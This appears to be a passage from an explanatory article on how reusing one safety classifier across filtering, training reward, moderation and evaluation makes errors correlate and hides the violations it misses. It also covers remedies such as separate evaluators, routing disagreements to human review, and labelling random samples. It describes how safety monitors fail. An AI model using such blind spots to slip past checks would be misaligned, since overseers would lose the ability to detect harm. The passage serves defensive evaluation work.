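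Using the same classifier throughout can also reduce the total number of false alarms. Two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items together flag 1.99% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they make the same errors. However, the errors then affect the same people each time. A classifier that mistakes a dialect for abuse could remove that dialect from the corpus, lower the reward for answers written in it and interrupt the people who use it. An evaluation with the same classifier would record the resulting evasive answers as safe.

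A developer can keep the shared policy but set a different threshold at each stage. Lowering the threshold catches violations that score just below the usual one, but a threshold low enough to catch a violation that scores 0.01 would also flag a huge amount of harmless text.

### Remedies and what they cost

François and colleagues' report came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in November 2024. François and colleagues point out that a classifier that misses something in production will also miss it during model development. They therefore suggest using a slower but better model offline. For example, they pair a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard in production with the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma offline.

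The larger model isn't necessarily better. In the Qwen team's comparison, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an average F1 of 70.0% on English prompts, below the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 at 79.4% and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard at 85.8%. It also scored slightly below the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. Policy differences explain some of this, since ShieldGemma covers only four kinds of harm. The comparison didn't include the small Llama Guard from the example, so the pairing might still work, but a developer would have to test both models on its own data and count the violations that both miss.

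For a pre-training corpus, the developer can save compute by running the larger model on just a sample, as long as the sample includes text that the small classifier passed.

A majority vote among several judges may do no better than the best judge alone. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three language models judged the safety of chatbot answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. Their majority vote agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the best judge alone.

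When several classifiers disagree, it is better to send the case to a human reviewer than to take a majority vote. If one classifier labels an answer harmful and two label it safe, a vote discards the warning, while a reviewer can check whether the warning was right. This takes reviewers' time, and many of the disagreements will come from differences in policy. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal a violation that every classifier misses.

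A separate evaluator stays independent only if the developer keeps it out of training. Using it to choose between versions of a model also makes it less independent. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score is doing best-of-N selection on whole models, and some of that version's lead will come from the evaluator's mistakes. Keeping a second evaluator for the final test avoids this, but the developer then has to maintain another classifier and use it only rarely.

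To keep filtering from weakening future classifiers, a developer can set aside unfiltered data and train a separate base model on it. Longpre and colleagues go further and recommend an inverse filter for models meant to recognise toxicity. A guard model can be much smaller than the chatbot it protects, so the extra training needn't be very expensive. But the developer has to store harmful material securely and avoid releasing the unfiltered model by mistake. The law limits this approach for child sexual abuse material, and François and colleagues note that possession laws make such datasets hard to share.

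All of these remedies depend on people to judge which classifier is right. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating a judge separately for each model it evaluates, using correct answers that don't come from the models, because the judge's errors depend on how similar it is to the model. For moderation, people would need to label the new model's own answers, including a random sample of those the classifier passed. An old test set can't replace these labels because it contains the kinds of mistakes that earlier models made. Human labels are imperfect too, and Welbl and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.49.

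People who label even a fairly small random sample of answers can find a large problem that the classifier misses. In the earlier example, the classifier would flag about one answer in 1,000 after training, whether the harm it missed had stayed level or tripled. People who labelled 1,000 random answers would expect to find about 11 harmful ones in the first case and 31 in the second.
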